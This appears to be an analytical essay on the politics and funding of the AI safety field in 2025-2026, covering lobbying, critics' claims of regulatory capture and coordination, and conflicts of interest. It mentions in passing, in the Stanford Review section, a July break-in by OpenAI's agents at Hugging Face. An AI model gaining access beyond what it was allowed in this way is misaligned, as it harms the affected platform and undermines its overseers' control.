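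Supporting a candidate doesn't guarantee loyalty either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor, who then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails" and says AI could "destroy our kids".

Public First can have the opposite effect if its money makes legislators less afraid to propose strict rules. Bores's defeat shows that the group can't promise to protect them. But a legislator who writes an AI bill can now expect millions of dollars in support if the industry attacks. Since the election, Lori Trahan has proposed a tougher version of her own bill, though we can't tell whether Public First's money influenced her. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028, when legislators will have voting records on AI that it can attack.

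## Is the field a coordinated lobby, and who controls it?

AI safety groups share donors, staff and friends, and some plan campaigns together. But there is little evidence that anyone directs the whole field or that it works for Anthropic. A few donors and their advisers have the most power in the field, and some of them have close ties to AI companies.

### What the critics accuse the field of

In October 2025 the White House's "AI czar", David Sacks, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

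*Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (The Decoder) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that dismissing safety as one company's commercial tactic was convenient for people who want faster AI development.

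Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which is strictest with the biggest companies and places little burden on most start-ups. If Sacks were right, we would expect the company to support laws that burden small rivals. Anthropic also asked California to weaken an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would be surprising if it were behind a regulatory frenzy. Its lobbying looks more like that of any large company that wants rules it can easily follow.

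Conservative journalists such as Wilcox and Crozier make the broader accusation that Anthropic's allies finance supposedly independent groups to spread alarm about AI. Sacks made a similar claim a few weeks after his first attack. Fortune (2025) reports that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network funded by effective altruist billionaires.

Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology. She has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium, and traced about half a billion dollars of the field's funding to effective altruism. The sum is plausible, since the donors on Manifund's list gave more than that in 2025 alone. But the money doesn't explain public fears well, because many of these groups warn about extinction, while Americans worry more about jobs and electricity.

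Weiss-Blatt also thinks journalists give the field too much credit. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she complains that a documentary put the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she describes as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. The comparison would look less lopsided if Yudkowsky were replaced by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has also warned about catastrophe.

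Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* argues that the movement attracted people with global poverty and then moved on to AI, which Coefficient Giving made a priority in 2016. AI's share of the money has grown, but Coefficient Giving hasn't abandoned the older cause. In August it put $212 million into malaria nets, more than it has given to any single AI project (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

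#### Ideology and present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise the field for different reasons. They trace its ideas to seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they call the "TESCREAL bundle". They connect these ideologies to eugenics, partly through a shared preoccupation with intelligence. They argue that believers hope superintelligence will create a utopia and fear it will kill everyone, and that this fear gives them another reason to build it first.

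The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic fits the last part of this argument well. The part about eugenics is less useful for judging the field today, because where an idea came from doesn't show whether it is true.

Their complaint that the field neglects people whom AI already harms is easier to test. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. But much of this gap comes from how the categories were defined. Each paper could belong to only one category, and research on discrimination counted as ethics, so a paper about racist software would rarely have counted as safety.

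Silva also notes that most frontier developers' safety policies set no threshold for racial discrimination at which the company must act, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's policies do cover discrimination. This is better evidence of neglect, because the gap is in the companies' own rules. It still doesn't show that worrying about extinction takes attention away from other problems. Safety's share of the papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. But the conferences also accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025, so ethics researchers could have published more than before even if their share fell.

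AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, makes a milder criticism. It takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets too much attention when existing models already urgently need governance. A government could accept this without deciding that safety researchers are insincere.

### The Stanford Review's case for a coordinated campaign

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published the most detailed version of the network argument. It claimed that effective altruists had made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. It said they exploited the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, then the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and finally Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

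The newspaper documents many links between the people involved:

- Page Hedley and Steven Adler lead Guidelight AI Standards, which helped organise the letter. Hedley used to be a director at Longview Philanthropy, and Adler gave money to a super PAC that gets most of its funding from Public First.
- Encode AI, which also helped with the letter, has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Future of Life Institute.
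- Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face incident with METR, has had money from both of those funders and from Coefficient Giving.
- Ajeya Cotra, an author of the investigation, used to work at Coefficient. She is married to Paul Christiano, who once shared a home with Dario Amodei.

Several other claims are wrong or leave out something important:

| Claim in the Stanford Review | What other evidence shows |
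|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn founded and leads both SFF and the Future of Life Institute | Tallinn funds SFF, but Ethan Ashkie is chief executive of the company that handles its grants. Tallinn was one of several founders of the institute, including Max Tegmark, and doesn't run it |
| 1,300 employees signed the letter on 28 July | 1,134 signed on the first day |
| The letter called on the government to slow AI development | It asked for a way to control the pace later |
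| Jay Obernolte introduced a bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident | He and Lori Trahan had released the first draft in June, before the incident |
| Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, which funds the super PAC Adler supported | Anthropic gave Public First's non-profit $20 million on condition that none of it went towards influencing federal elections |

None of these errors disproves the links between the people. The harder question is whether the links show a plan, since a small field with few funders would produce many of them anyway. Suppose half of all safety groups received money from the same donor. If we picked four groups at random, the chance that at least two of them shared this donor would be:

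1 − (0.5^4 + 4 × 0.5^4) = 11/16, or 69%

The newspaper looked for connections among Guidelight, Encode, METR and Redwood. It counted several donors, past jobs, forum accounts, marriages and former relationships, so it was almost certain to find some. To show that the groups had planned a campaign together, it would need evidence less likely to turn up by chance, such as messages between them or a grant that required a recipient to take part.

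The newspaper's evidence about Coxon is better. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X, so he had obviously arranged it in advance. His account was less than a week old and had no followers. Yet within 15 minutes three accounts had reposted the announcement, including those of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Their owners may have known it was coming, or just read the interview. Even if they did know, helping a colleague publicise his resignation doesn't mean they were working with Amodei or members of Congress.

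The timing also counts against the theory. Nobody in the supposed network could have known that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face. Advocates may well have used the incident to promote changes they already wanted, as other campaigners do after an oil spill or a train crash. These groups wanted the same outcome, which would put them on one "side" in Baumgartner and colleagues' sense, and some of them openly cooperated on the letter.

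The newspaper does identify one worrying relationship. People with social ties to Anthropic's chief executive investigated a failure at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. This matters less because OpenAI had disclosed the failure itself, but METR and Redwood would be more convincing if they investigated Anthropic just as thoroughly.

### Is the community "structurally power-seeking"?

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking" in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024). He meant that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, such as raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants. He was not calling its members selfish, and he accepted that nobody can achieve anything without some power.

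Ngo thought the community sought power more than most advocacy groups do. He reasoned that its members start with the results they want and work back to the actions needed, and power is useful for almost any result. He also pointed to their great sense of urgency and their focus on elites.

Outsiders can't easily tell a well-meant bid for power from a selfish one, so Ngo expected them to resist both. That resistance could lead people worried about AI to seek more control, which would provoke more resistance. He advised the community to inform the public and to support competent decision-makers, including those not yet worried about AI. He also wanted its members to stop thinking it was their job to "ensure" a good outcome.

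Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that the community was no longer a single power base, though he accepted that it had been more like one before FTX collapsed. Since then, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, had barred Coefficient from recommending grants to organisations that build the rationalist community, including Habryka's own. Habryka said he had spent about 40% of his time over a year and a half trying to reform effective altruism, and had also taken steps to get the EA community to shut down.

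Ngo was only partly persuaded. He agreed that Habryka's organisation sought power less than most, but compared Habryka to an Episcopalian who tells a Muslim neighbour that he has little in common with the Baptists. The differences matter a great deal to insiders, but outsiders see groups that share friends and support many of the same policies. Ngo suggested judging the community's unity by how fiercely its members fight and how many policies they agree on.

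Events since then have weakened Habryka's argument. According to Manifund, Moskovitz planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new system for distributing donations. The system normally takes a 3% fee, so Habryka's organisation can now earn money from the donor whose foundation had refused to support it. Ngo is one of the system's evaluators. The two men may still disagree about power, but their parts of the community are working together.

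### The backlash of September 2026

Two years after Ngo's warning, the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous".

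Hegseth's complaint fits Ngo's prediction well, because it is about who controls the military, not whether AI is dangerous. But officials had other reasons to attack the movement. They wanted to avoid regulation, feared losing ground to China and worried that a slowdown would hurt the stock market. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just called for slower development, so the administration might have attacked the movement even if its members had never sought power.

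Effective altruism is also an easy target for a Republican government. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members leaned left and their average age was about 32. A later reviewer of Ngo's essay thought Ngo had underestimated how hard it was to avoid polarisation in America. On this view, AI safety would have become partisan as soon as enough voters cared about it, however modestly its advocates behaved.

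We would expect a backlash if either Ngo or the reviewer were right, so we can't tell from the attacks which of them is. A better test would be whether politicians treat groups that only inform the public more kindly than groups that seek positions of power. The administration didn't distinguish between the two in its slogans.

The attacks don't seem to have calmed the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that opposition to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. The summer's security incidents may explain much of that growth.

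### Do funders steer research?

Research papers often don't seem to follow grants, as they would be expected to if donors controlled the field's research. This finding comes from data on 323 events in the field's history from 2005 to mid-2026 and from counts of research papers. Interpretability received only about $1 million in itemised grants, but the annual number of papers on its main methods rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Based on the average across research areas, it received about 37 times as much attention as its grants would predict. Evaluation received about $97 million, mostly from new government institutes and nearly all in 2024 and 2025. Donors did fund work on AI control from 2021, before many papers appeared.

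These figures leave out a lot of money, though. They include about $335 million in itemised grants from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026, less than Coefficient says it committed in 2025 alone. They also exclude company salaries, which probably matter most for interpretability. Dan Hendrycks blamed a fashion in interpretability on Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, and that kind of influence would barely appear in a list of grants. So the data are good evidence against the simple theory that donors buy papers on topics they choose, but weak evidence that researchers are independent.

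Donors have more obvious power over which organisations exist. Good Ventures' ban ruled out a whole category of grants, including grants for these groups' projects unrelated to community building. Moskovitz did not believe in the work and thought it harmed his reputation. Other donors could step in, but few could have replaced Coefficient, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the listed money in 2025.

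### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chose its grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a useful case because it publishes so much about how it works, including its mistakes. Outside evaluators called recommenders assess applications, and donors use their assessments to decide what to fund. In 2024 SFF added separate tracks, with their own recommenders, for projects that promote freedom and fairness. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who have criticised the field's narrow definition of safety, among the 2025 fairness recommenders. So at least one major donor takes advice from people who dispute the field's priorities.

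Tallinn was the only donor in SFF's 2025 round, but Moskovitz joined him in 2026. Manifund reports that SFF had expected the Freedom Track to distribute $2 million to $4 million that year, but it received $31.22 million, nearly half of the total and more than twice as much as the main track.

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that handles the grants, also claimed a right to refuse them. It asked a panel of nine outside organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants whose possible harms people disagreed about. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC wrongly told evaluators the panel could approve or veto grants, when it could only advise. SFC then declined some grants that evaluators had recommended. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the misunderstanding and acknowledged that the process had caused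 delays and a backlash from some evaluators.

Advice from specialists could stop a donor from funding something harmful. But SFC chose organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding, so existing grantees gave opinions on projects that might compete with them. Five of the nine organisations have not agreed to be named, and only SFC's staff and the donors can see what each one said. An applicant is therefore unlikely to find out whether a competitor opposed the grant.

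SFC says it doesn't want to work with people who advocate violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. The first rule is easy to defend, but the second could give SFC a good deal of power over political groups, because one person may see a protest as inflammatory and another may see it as a proportionate response to the risk of extinction.

SFF has also shared some of its power with about 40 people, who can each approve faster grants from their own budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. These budgets total about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began, but SFF still chooses who gets one.

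### Conflicts of interest

People close to Coefficient have several ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz backed Anthropic early. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient and, according to Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving*, sits on its board. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Coefficient also stands to gain from the industry's success. Berger, its chief executive, expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy, and some of the new donors may want Coefficient's advice.

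These ties don't prove that Coefficient protects Anthropic. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, published Hashim's argument that Anthropic's draft bill was too weak. But an organisation might avoid certain subjects for fear of losing its next grant, even if its funder never asks it to, and outsiders would rarely see that happen.

In October 2026, Coefficient announced that it and Good Ventures would, by default, give away their shares in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. The shares will go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies that its policy work might affect. Manifund says Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

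The arrangement stops Coefficient from profiting directly when a policy helps one of these companies. Coefficient may still benefit indirectly, because it already gives the malaria charity large sums. If the donated shares rose by $100 million, it could cut its own malaria grants by that amount and spend the money on AI policy. The promise also applies only "by default" and doesn't remove board members' personal and family ties to Anthropic.

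A larger conflict of interest may come from Anthropic's wealth. Some effective altruists worry that the company's founders and employees will end up funding the organisations meant to hold it to account. Even if no donor threatened anybody, groups whose work suits Anthropic could grow faster because its shareholders like them, while groups that want to stop its research might have to find other donors or stay small.

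One member of the movement suggested that this worry would look justified if Anthropic's shares supplied more than 40% of the money for AI safety non-profits within five years, and if groups calling for binding limits grew more slowly than the rest. In PierreChuzeville's model, Anthropic's founders alone supply 54% of the money available each year from 2028. The first condition could therefore be met easily if the founders keep their pledges and have the priorities the model assumes.

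Governments could reduce this dependence by funding more of the work themselves. Some private funders, such as the Astralis Foundation, already keep their money separate from the industry's. Testing organisations have a more immediate problem, because companies often pay for tests of their own models. For example, OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs when the biosecurity group tested GPT-5.5.

### Disagreements inside the field

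The field's members disagree about its most basic political question, whether to stop or regulate the development of superintelligence. ControlAI wants a ban, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, supports some of the strictest proposals. Dario Amodei rejects a general halt and prefers limits on the pace of development, with outside checks on companies.

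The dispute between supporters of regulation and supporters of a ban depends partly on whether researchers could learn to control a superintelligent system before somebody builds one. People who think researchers couldn't do so in time see little use in a law that only requires the builder to publish a safety plan. The dispute also depends on whether governments could enforce a halt, above all in China. Supporters of regulation worry that a ban in one country would hand the lead to another, which is why supporters of a ban want an international agreement.

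Advocates also disagree about tactics. In June, prominent safety groups rejected a federal bill that Leicht thought was close to the best deal they would get. Alfour considers investing in Anthropic a distraction from warning the public, but many of the company's safety researchers think they can do more good by working there. If Anthropic controlled the field, it would be strange for so many people in it to campaign for laws that would stop its main business.

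By Ngo's two standards, the field is more united than these arguments suggest. Its members mostly criticise one another in essays and private memos, and few try to defeat one another in court or at elections. They also agree on several policies. In 2025, groups with very different views of Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws, and most would like independent audits of frontier developers. Politicians voting on these measures will therefore often find the field in agreement, even though its members disagree about whether companies should be building frontier systems.
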